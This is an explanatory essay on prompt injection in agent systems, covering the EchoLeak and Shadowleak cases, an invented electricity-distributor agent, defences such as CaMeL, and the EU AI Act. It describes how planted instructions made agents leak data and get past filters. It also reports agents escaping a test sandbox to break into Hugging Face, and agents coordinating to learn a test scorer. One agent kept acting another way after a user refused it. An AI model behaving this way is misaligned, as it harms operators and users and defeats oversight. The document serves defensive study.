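# Security duties for prompt injection in critical systems: assigning them, auditing them and deciding who pays for harm

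## What prompt injection is and why it raises a question of duty

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The model reads an email, web page or document that contains an instruction, and follows that instruction against the wishes of the people who run the system. The term dates from 2022. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a paper for US state and local governments, attackers are already testing the technique to steal information and get into networks.

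A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing until it can predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text it receives is called the prompt, and it generates its output one token at a time. On its own, a model can only output text. An agent is a system in which a model also chooses and carries out actions through tools, which are ordinary software that sends an email, searches a database or changes a record. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in the details, and the surrounding software executes it. The tool's result then goes back into the prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that every such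 component gives attackers another way in.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system, for instance into a company's public chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and plants the instruction in content that it will later retrieve or receive. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter whose system adds each candidate's CV to a prompt asking a model to score whether it meets the job's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's in a single run of text. A stranger's CV is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or tool result that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered.

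### Why nobody expects a complete cure

The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, observes that security professionals tend to treat prompt injection as a form of SQL injection, and he considers this mistake dangerous.

SQL injection is an older kind of attack that exploits SQL, the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a web page asks for a visitor's name and the program behind it pastes the answer straight into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to copy the database's entire contents. Programmers have known for years how to prevent this. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's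 text separately. The database treats that text as a value and cannot run it, whatever it says. This works because a database distinguishes the commands it executes from the data it stores or compares.

A language model has no such division between instructions and data. The recruiter's request and the candidate's CV enter as one sequence of tokens, and the model computes a likely continuation of the whole. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions over others, mark off the untrusted passages or scan for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They make an attack harder, but an instruction can be reworded in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will always miss some. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

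The word "may" is needed because the premise describes how current models work, while the conclusion is a forecast that a different design could one day overturn. Even OpenAI, which has much to gain from a fix, wrote that same month that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder, an AI news site, objected to the comparison because people can learn to spot a scam, whereas this weakness lies in the model's architecture. It argued that likening the two shifts responsibility from OpenAI to its users. The objection is fair, but it leaves open what duty OpenAI has if no technical fix exists.

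David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than a faulty database. The phrase adapts a much older idea from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, in which the deputy is a compiler, a program that translates code, at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given it permission to write in the compiler's own directory, so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

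The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own authority to carry out the customer's request. Hardy asks who is to blame, and he clears the code that wrote the output. That code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the company added the permission. His remedy is to replace file names with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would then write the customer's output using only the customer's capability.

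Hardy's compiler could be fixed because software could keep its two sources of authority apart. A language model cannot reliably identify whose request it is acting on, which is why David C calls it "inherently" confusable. He says an attack on a system with tools could do as much damage as if the attacker had direct access to those tools. He advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. Some risk will remain after all the chosen defences are in place, and if a system cannot tolerate this residual risk, a language model may be the wrong thing to use.

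A company that leaves a web form open to SQL injection has failed to apply a known fix, but no such fix exists for prompt injection. Nobody could meet a legal duty to eliminate the flaw, so any workable rule has to specify how much the risk must be reduced and who is responsible for reducing it.

### Neighbouring problems

Jailbreaking is the attack most closely related to prompt injection. A jailbreaker is a user who talks a model out of its developer's safeguards, typically to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. In an indirect injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. Writers do not always separate the two terms. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack of that name, classifies the "DAN" role-play prompt, which people used to get round ChatGPT's filters, as prompt injection. The distinction matters for assigning duties because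 a jailbreaker has usually accepted terms of use that a company can enforce, while the author of a poisoned email has accepted no such terms.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker present. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated, with some of the models' usual refusals reduced. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. OpenAI (2026) attributed the episode to models "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's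 automatic scorer worked. These agents acted on text that other agents had written, but no outsider had planted an instruction. Investigators of a break-in therefore have reason to ask early whether there was an attacker.

Even specialists can find it hard to tell what counts as prompt injection. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote about an exploit against an AI agent, and a reader pointed out that the model had never followed an instruction from the malicious website. Willison (2026) agreed and reclassified it as a "confused environment" attack, in which the agent's surroundings produce the exploit. A contract that covers only "prompt injection" could leave out such a case.

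### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025.

The attack began with one email to an employee of the target organisation, containing instructions worded like a normal request to a human colleague. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. Following the planted instructions, it placed confidential data inside the web address of an image in its answer. The image loaded automatically, which sent the address and the data in it towards the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, the researchers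 got past a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites for images.

EchoLeak could expose more or less anything the employee could open. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published the vulnerability on 11 June. It reported no exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, but the extraction they describe is the researchers' demonstration, and no actual theft is known.

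Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database rate its severity differently. The entry reproduced by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists Microsoft's score as 9.3 (critical) and the US database's as 7.5 (high) on the standard ten-point scale. Microsoft assumed that the damage reaches beyond Copilot to other components and that an attacker could alter some data, while the US score is based on neither assumption.

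Customers had nothing to install, which was convenient but also shows how little they controlled. For about four months, Microsoft knew of a vulnerability that could leak its customers' files, and the customers could not see or fix it. They could have stopped Copilot from reading outside email, as one security specialist later recommended to SC Media, but that would have made the assistant less useful.

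A related flaw, Shadowleak, left customers with even less evidence. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the service's side sent the request that carried the data out, so a company checking its own browsers and laptops might have found no trace of it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

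### Who is involved

Six parties recur in cases like these. The model developer trains and supplies the language model. The application builder combines it with instructions, data and tools into a product, and the operator runs that product in its own work (the EU AI Act calls the operator a deployer). The other three are the suppliers of tools and data, the user and the attacker. One company can hold several of these roles. Documents also use the labels differently. In the guidance from ASD's ACSC, the "developer" is whoever designs the agent, which is closer to the application builder here than to the model developer.

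| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and test results; sometimes the prompts sent to a model it hosts | How readily the model follows planted instructions |
| Application builder | The product's instructions, data sources and tools | The design, including checks on each tool call |
| Operator | Its own business, the cost of a wrong action, and such logs as the product offers | Which data, accounts and tools to connect; who approves actions; whether to switch the agent off |
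| Tool or data supplier | Requests arriving from the agent's account | What the tool accepts; who can write to the data source |
| User | The answer on the screen, seldom the text behind it | Their own requests, and whether to check the result |
| Attacker | Public facts about the target and any reply that comes back | The untrusted content |

The attacker's row is the shortest, but what it lists is enough for an attack. Knowledge and control are divided among the defenders. A model developer can test a model against thousands of planted instructions but may not know which of a customer's tools is dangerous, while the operator knows that well but cannot retrain the model. In interim advice of August 2026, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

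### An agent at an electricity distributor

The stakes are highest in a critical system, one whose failure could endanger life or health or interrupt an essential service such as power, payments or hospital care. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies write that agentic AI increasingly operates across critical infrastructure and defence, but on the same page they advise organisations to use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

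In this invented but ordinary example, an electricity distributor, which runs the local network between the high-voltage grid and people's homes, uses an agent to handle maintenance correspondence. An application builder made the agent using a model that another company developed. The agent reads 2,000 emails a month from outside the distributor. It drafts work orders and can request planned outages, in which the distributor cuts the supply to part of the network so that crews can work safely.

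An attacker sends an email that appears to come from a contractor and contains text that the model follows as an instruction. The agent then requests an outage for work that nobody has ordered. If the outage goes ahead, homes lose power, and some of them may contain medical equipment that needs it.

Without anyone stealing a password, the request arrives in the right format from an account with permission to make it, so the outage-planning software has no obvious reason to refuse it. ASD's ACSC describes the same problem in a scenario about a purchasing agent, where the audit logs look legitimate and the misuse is detected late because the agent acts under a trusted identity.

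Each company can offer a defence. The model developer did not know that its model would handle outages. The application builder can reply that the distributor asked for the outage tool, and the distributor can reply that it bought a finished product and could not inspect the model. The supplier of the planning software received a valid request. Hardy settled his own case by finding the point at which someone gave the compiler a permission it should not have had. In the distributor's case, two companies were involved at that point, because the builder put outside email and the outage tool into the same agent and the distributor switched the agent on.

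## Deciding what the system may be allowed to do

The application builder and the distributor could have spotted the danger of combining outside email with the outage tool before they switched the agent on. Slides from a UT Austin course, which credit the idea to OpenAI, describe every attack as an untrusted source paired with a dangerous "sink", an action that can change or disclose something. The builder and the distributor need to find every such pair and decide what to do about it.

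### Tracing the paths

1. List every source of untrusted content.
2. List every action the system can take, including those nobody expects it to use.
3. For each source, work out which actions its text can reach.
4. Remove, restrict or gate each path.

The first list of sources is usually too short. For a browser agent, OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds tool results, the output of other agents and an agent's stored memory. People also tend to leave out actions that look passive, such as displaying an image, which was the harmful action in EchoLeak.

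For the third step, the safe assumption is that any text in the prompt can trigger any tool available at that moment, because the model processes the whole prompt as one sequence. The main task is then to find out what text can get into the prompt, including by indirect routes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the user has forbidden this disclosure. Anyone tracing paths therefore has to follow the files an agent writes as well as the ones it receives.

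Suppose the distributor's agent can search network records, reply to emails, draft work orders and request outages. Its paths look like this.

| Source | How the text gets into the prompt | Actions within reach | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside emails and attachments | The agent reads them on arrival | All four | Homes lose power, or network records leave in a reply |
| Notes that contractors type into job records | The agent looks up the job | All four | The same, with no suspicious email to find afterwards |
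| The agent's own earlier drafts | The agent reopens a job | All four | An old injection takes effect weeks later |
| Results from the planning software | They return after each request | All four | Depends on who else can write there |

Four sources and four actions make sixteen paths, all of them open. The distributor can remove a path by taking away the source or the tool. It can restrict a path by limiting what passes along it, for example to a job number. It can also gate a path by requiring a person or a separate program to approve each action. Removal is best where the business can do without the source or tool, since nobody then has to maintain a rule or stay alert.

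The tracing has to be repeated whenever someone adds a tool or a data source. Hardy's compiler was safe until Tymshare gave it one more permission. In the purchasing-agent scenario from ASD's ACSC, the organisation assessed permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents later relied on that agent's output.

### The privileges of whoever wrote the text

David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is handling text someone else supplied, it should be able to do only what that person would be allowed to do. Nobody would give a stranger the outage tool, so a model reading a stranger's email should not have it either.

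The NCSC's rule is stricter than least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. The distributor's agent arguably met the least-privilege standard, because somebody had made requesting outages part of its task. Under the NCSC's rule, the permission depends on what the model has just read. A contractor may propose a date for its own job, so a model reading that contractor's email may record a proposed date and do nothing else.

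Software can apply the rule with labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which every piece of data is labelled trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. The prompt has a label too, so a single outside email makes the whole prompt untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the label and allows a consequential action only if the decision arose in a trusted prompt. A separate policy lets data leave when every recipient already has the right to read it. Narisetty and colleagues trace the use of trust labels to Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and may no longer change anything above it.

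Somebody still has to attach the first label correctly. A sender's address can be false, and a forwarded email may contain text from several people, in which case it is cautious to apply the privileges of the least trusted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most schemes treat whatever the user types as trusted, which is unsafe when the user pastes in text from a web page. They also warn that the deployed version of FIDES, the Microsoft system on which Kolluri and colleagues build, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

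The rule is hardest to keep when outside text is supposed to cause an action. "Read this email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" is a reasonable request, but it gives a stranger some influence over the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field.

### What a duty could call for

A law, contract or standard could require any of several defences, and they differ a great deal in what they promise.

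| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs for suspicious text | Nothing, though it stops some attacks | False alarms and extra processing | The attacker rewords the instruction |
| Training the model to prefer its operator's instructions | Nothing, though it can lower the success rate a great deal | Work that only the model developer can do | The attacker keeps trying |
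| Marking untrusted text in the prompt | Nothing, though it makes attacks harder | Very little | The model follows the marked text anyway |
| Deterministic safeguard | The system cannot act outside the stated limit | Lost functions, slower work and upkeep | The attack stays inside the limit, or the limit is wrong |
| Human approval | A chance to refuse | Staff time and delay | The person approves from habit or lacks the facts |

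Filters look for attacks that resemble earlier ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with a plausible story. For example, an email saying that the control room has already agreed to Thursday's outage contains no phrase that a filter would recognize as an attack.

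Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 injected tasks against each of five models with no defences outside the model. Attacks achieved their goal in 36.1% of attempts against GPT-4.1, an older model, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution that the zero may reflect the attacks in the test and does not show immunity. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 1.5% chance, fifty emails would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and they would not stand out among the 2,000 the distributor receives each month.

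Marking means telling the model which passages are data, for instance by enclosing them in tags. David C cites Microsoft research showing that marking makes injection harder. Marking takes so little to add that there is hardly a reason to omit it. However, adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence in place, have since broken it, along with published filters and training methods.

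A deterministic safeguard is a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. The planning software might refuse every outage request from the agent's account, or the mail server might let the agent send email only to addresses on file. An auditor can check such a limit by attempting the forbidden action, so the limit is far easier to write into a contract than a promise that the model will resist manipulation.

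Restricting tool calls can make a system complete fewer legitimate tasks and use more computation. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security, tested Progent, a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. On a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed during attacks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many model calls. The defence is not wholly deterministic, because here a language model writes Progent's rules and may widen them during the task. One hand-written adaptive attack on the rule-writing model did no better on average than the standard attack, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

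### Approval by habit

Many products rely on a person to approve risky actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, which makes read-only tool calls by itself and asks the user about the rest. This arrangement makes a named person responsible, but the protection it gives depends on how often that person refuses a bad request.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably routine, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more worrying test, reported by the website Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%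 of the same commands, but it is itself a model that an attacker can try to fool. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for its individual and team plans but left it optional for large enterprises.

Fatigue is only part of the explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed software practitioners, adds that users may keep approving requests because they need to get on with their work, rather than because they trust the agent more. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued another way.

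Better information helps people refuse an agent's bad proposals. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the bad proposals. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction with a full log of events lowered it to 32.5%. A fourth display combined these facts into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but volunteers still approved 24.2%. With this display, they also took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt and turned down slightly more legitimate requests. The study was small and exploratory, and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

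Setting permission rules in advance may not protect people better than judging each action as it comes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested both approaches with 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of them outside what the user had asked for. Those who judged each action as it came let through about 40% of the seven. Those who first wrote standing rules let through about 60%, because they mostly chose "ask me" and then said yes when asked. The agent took the unwanted actions on its own initiative, with no attacker trying to make them look plausible.

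Kolluri and colleagues would ask for human approval less often, using labels to limit requests to actions that break a policy. On a standard test, a basic version needed up to a third fewer approvals and completed no fewer tasks. Their fuller design, Prudentia, also lets a person endorse a document once, so if a trusted colleague's email contains ten errands, the agent can run all ten after a single approval. However, a person who endorses an email also endorses any hidden text in it.

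A duty of "human oversight" therefore achieves little unless it also specifies what the reviewer sees and how many requests arrive in a day. ASD's ACSC adds the sensible condition that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

### Designs that keep outside text away from the controls

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents could do safely. They hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs, three of which apply directly to the distributor.

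In a plan-then-execute design, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a fixed address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add an action or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email. If an assistant answers outside mail, a hidden instruction could make it include confidential details in the reply, using characters that do not show on screen.

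The map-reduce design gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a restricted answer. For example, to collect a month's invoices, the system has a separate model check each file and answer yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats the other files.

The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more flexible. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then direct a message to VAR1 without receiving the address itself.

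### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", develops the dual-model design into a working system. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the simple task of finding Bob's address in a message channel and telling him that the meeting is at three.

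The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the channel's messages in a variable whose contents never reach the privileged model.

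For the second step, the interpreter passes those messages to the quarantined model, which must return an email address. If an attacker has posted in the channel, the post may cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. But it cannot add a fourth step to the program, because the program is already written and the model that wrote it never receives the post.

The false address is still a problem, and capabilities are used to handle it. As in Hardy's remedy for the compiler, authority is attached to the thing it concerns. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and the people allowed to read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Just before the message is sent, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool, the address and the tags, and can block any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

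Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that none of the injections it was built to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than filters, since each task can involve writing a program, correcting its errors and calling the quarantined model several times.

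Seven points is a low estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion. In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, applied it to teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. It lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, so the reduction may keep shrinking.

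CaMeL leaves several things unprotected. An injected document can still produce a misleading summary, which CaMeL's designers did not try to prevent. They also demonstrated two ways information can leak through the program's behaviour, such as whether it stops with an error, rather than through the values it handles. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that CaMeL also assumes each tool does what its description says. Somebody also has to write the policies, because without them CaMeL protects the sequence of steps but does not block the false address.

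### What has followed CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee fails when protected agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants and told a notification agent to send Julie a summary on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. Neither the coordinator nor the database agent obeyed it, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

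Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has agents communicate through two channels. One carries instructions and may contain nothing derived from a tool's output. The other carries everything else, as variables that the receiving planner cannot read. In their tests, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points in the test of professional tasks. For a buyer, this means that two products, each with a sound guarantee, can form an unsafe system once someone connects them.

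CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every route the program could take and tests each route against rules about order, such as a rule that no one may disconnect a computer from the network until the incident team has approved. If a route breaks a rule, the system's planner is shown that route and tries again. A distributor could use the same method to reject any plan that requests an outage before a human planner has agreed to it. The method is conservative when a program repeats steps, so it will sometimes block a safe plan.

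FIDES is less rigid than CaMeL. Its planner may read a variable's contents when necessary, but the software then treats the planner as contaminated and limits its later actions. This comes close to implementing the NCSC's rule in code.

Widely used programming agents combine simpler measures. Yan describes Claude Code as having rules to allow, ask about or deny particular actions, automatic review, and sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated area. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mix. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but demanding to maintain, since each new capability needs its own configuration. An operator can ask for most of these measures today without waiting for a product based on CaMeL.

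### Redesigning the distributor's agent

The simplest and most useful change at the distributor is for the application builder to remove the outage tool from the agent and for the distributor to withdraw the matching permission from the agent's account in the planning software. Withdrawing the permission matters because a later update to the agent could restore the tool by mistake.

Each email then goes to a reading model with no tools and no access to network records. The model can only fill in a form with a job number, an equipment number, a proposed date and a type of work chosen from a fixed list. The form has no free-text field, because such a field could carry an injected instruction. Ordinary software rejects the form unless the job is open, the equipment is part of that job and the sender's company holds the contract. If the form passes, the software creates a draft work order and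 sends a standard reply to the address in the contractor's file. Anything that does not fit the form goes to a member of staff.

If the work needs an outage, a planner enters the request. The planner's screen shows the number of homes affected and any customer who has registered medical equipment. These facts come from the distributor's own records, not from the email. If the job is not already in the maintenance schedule, the planner phones the contractor using the number on file.

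Two narrow paths remain of the original sixteen. An email can influence a draft work order or trigger a standard reply. If 40 of the 2,000 monthly emails concern outages and each takes a planner ten minutes, the human step takes less than seven hours a month.

An attacker can still forge an email that names an open job and the right equipment. The email will produce a valid form, and a hurried planner may accept it. A clerk reading the same email could make the same mistake, so the redesign returns the risk to roughly what it was before the agent was introduced. An attacker could also send many plausible requests so that planners get used to approving them. Limiting the number of requests per contractor would help prevent this.

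An attack that suppresses a report is harder to deal with. Hidden text in an email about a damaged power line could cause the model reading it to classify the email as routine paperwork. This would leave a dangerous line live for longer without any tool call or misuse of permissions. Some reports will still arrive late, but the builder can reduce the risk by letting the model raise an email's priority without letting it lower the priority or close the matter, and by having staff read a daily sample of the emails classified as routine.

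### Whether agents should do such work at all

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would have ruled out the original design. They reason that security practices, evaluation methods and standards are immature. Until that changes, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. David C's warning about residual risk supports the same caution.

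However, the same agencies acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure, and leaving them out has drawbacks too. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told security leaders that AI can significantly improve their defences. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting it, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before widening an agent's autonomy and privileges. The joint guidance also recommends this staged deployment. It describes what approval a high-stakes action should need, which would be unnecessary if agents were never to be involved in one. The low-risk limit is therefore best read as temporary.

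Much of the disagreement is about what "low-risk" describes. An agent that handles maintenance correspondence could cut the power to someone's ventilator if it has access to the outage tool, even though its task sounds harmless. The path table gives a better test than the name of the task. An agent's work is low-risk if the operator could accept the worst action that untrusted text can make the agent take. The redesigned agent comes much closer to passing this test, even though it works inside a critical system, provided the distributor has another way to hear quickly about damaged lines.

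In a staged deployment, a trial without incidents is poor evidence for giving an agent more power. A trial will reveal ordinary mistakes, but an agent open to prompt injection can work perfectly for a year until someone decides to attack it. Each new stage therefore needs a new check of the paths an attack could take and a deliberate attempt to break in.

The cautious side has the better case on the outage tool. Deterministic safeguards look promising, but few researchers have tested them against determined attackers, and a mistake in a rule could kill someone, while the benefit is saving a planner a few hours. The case against letting a model draft the work orders is much weaker.

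## Finding the legal security duties that apply in every sector

The electricity distributor has good engineering reasons to take the outage tool away from its agent. Whether the law also requires this is harder to establish, because the main security statutes of the European Union, Britain, the United States and Singapore do not mention prompt injection. Any duty has to come from general laws, most of them drafted before agents were in common use.

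These EU laws apply under different conditions. The AI Act's main duties depend on what a system is for, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products that are sold. The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in certain sectors, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone who handles personal data. The distributor therefore needs to know what its agent is for, who supplied it, which sector its own business belongs to and whose data the agent reads.

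### Whether Article 15 of the AI Act covers prompt injection

The AI Act puts its main security duty on the provider of a "high-risk" system. For the distributor's agent, the provider is normally the application builder. Being based in California would not exempt the builder, because Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that sell in the Union wherever they are established.

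*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Paragraph 5 also requires it to be "resilient" against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The paragraph lists attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

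Prompt injection is not on the list, and none of the entries fits it well. Poisoning corrupts the training data or a pre-trained component, but a planted email reaches the model after training. Adversarial examples come closer, since the Act describes them as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". But researchers coined that term for inputs such as an image with a few pixels altered so that a classifier misreads it. A model that follows a clearly worded instruction is arguably not making a mistake, because its developer trained it to follow instructions. EchoLeak was a confidentiality attack in the everyday sense, although specialists often use the phrase for attacks that extract a model's training data. The term "model flaws" is vague enough to cover almost any weakness.

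The general rule in Article 15 is a firmer basis than the list for covering indirect prompt injection. The writer of a poisoned email is a third party with no authority to direct the agent, and the email alters what the agent does by exploiting a weakness in it. The list only says what the measures "shall include", so the rule can cover an attack that the list omits. Article 15 also applies to the whole system, including the tools and permissions that the provider chose to connect. A provider would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the failure to separate instructions from data is no vulnerability because all language models share it. Indirect prompt injection is very likely covered, though no court will apply the article until it takes effect.

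Direct injection is a less certain case. A customer typing into a company's chatbot is an authorised user, and it is debatable whether sending a hostile message also makes that customer an "unauthorised third party".

Article 15 does not specify how much resilience is enough. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in it because the technical solutions must suit the risks and circumstances. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the provisions and is intended to inform the standards and measurement methods meant to fill them in. Since nobody can make a language model immune to injection, "resilient" cannot sensibly mean that every attack fails. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that an operator can expect.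 A measured attack success rate would fit naturally there.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

These duties apply only if the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses, and its entry for critical infrastructure covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry plainly doesn't cover an agent that answers a utility's press enquiries.

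The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

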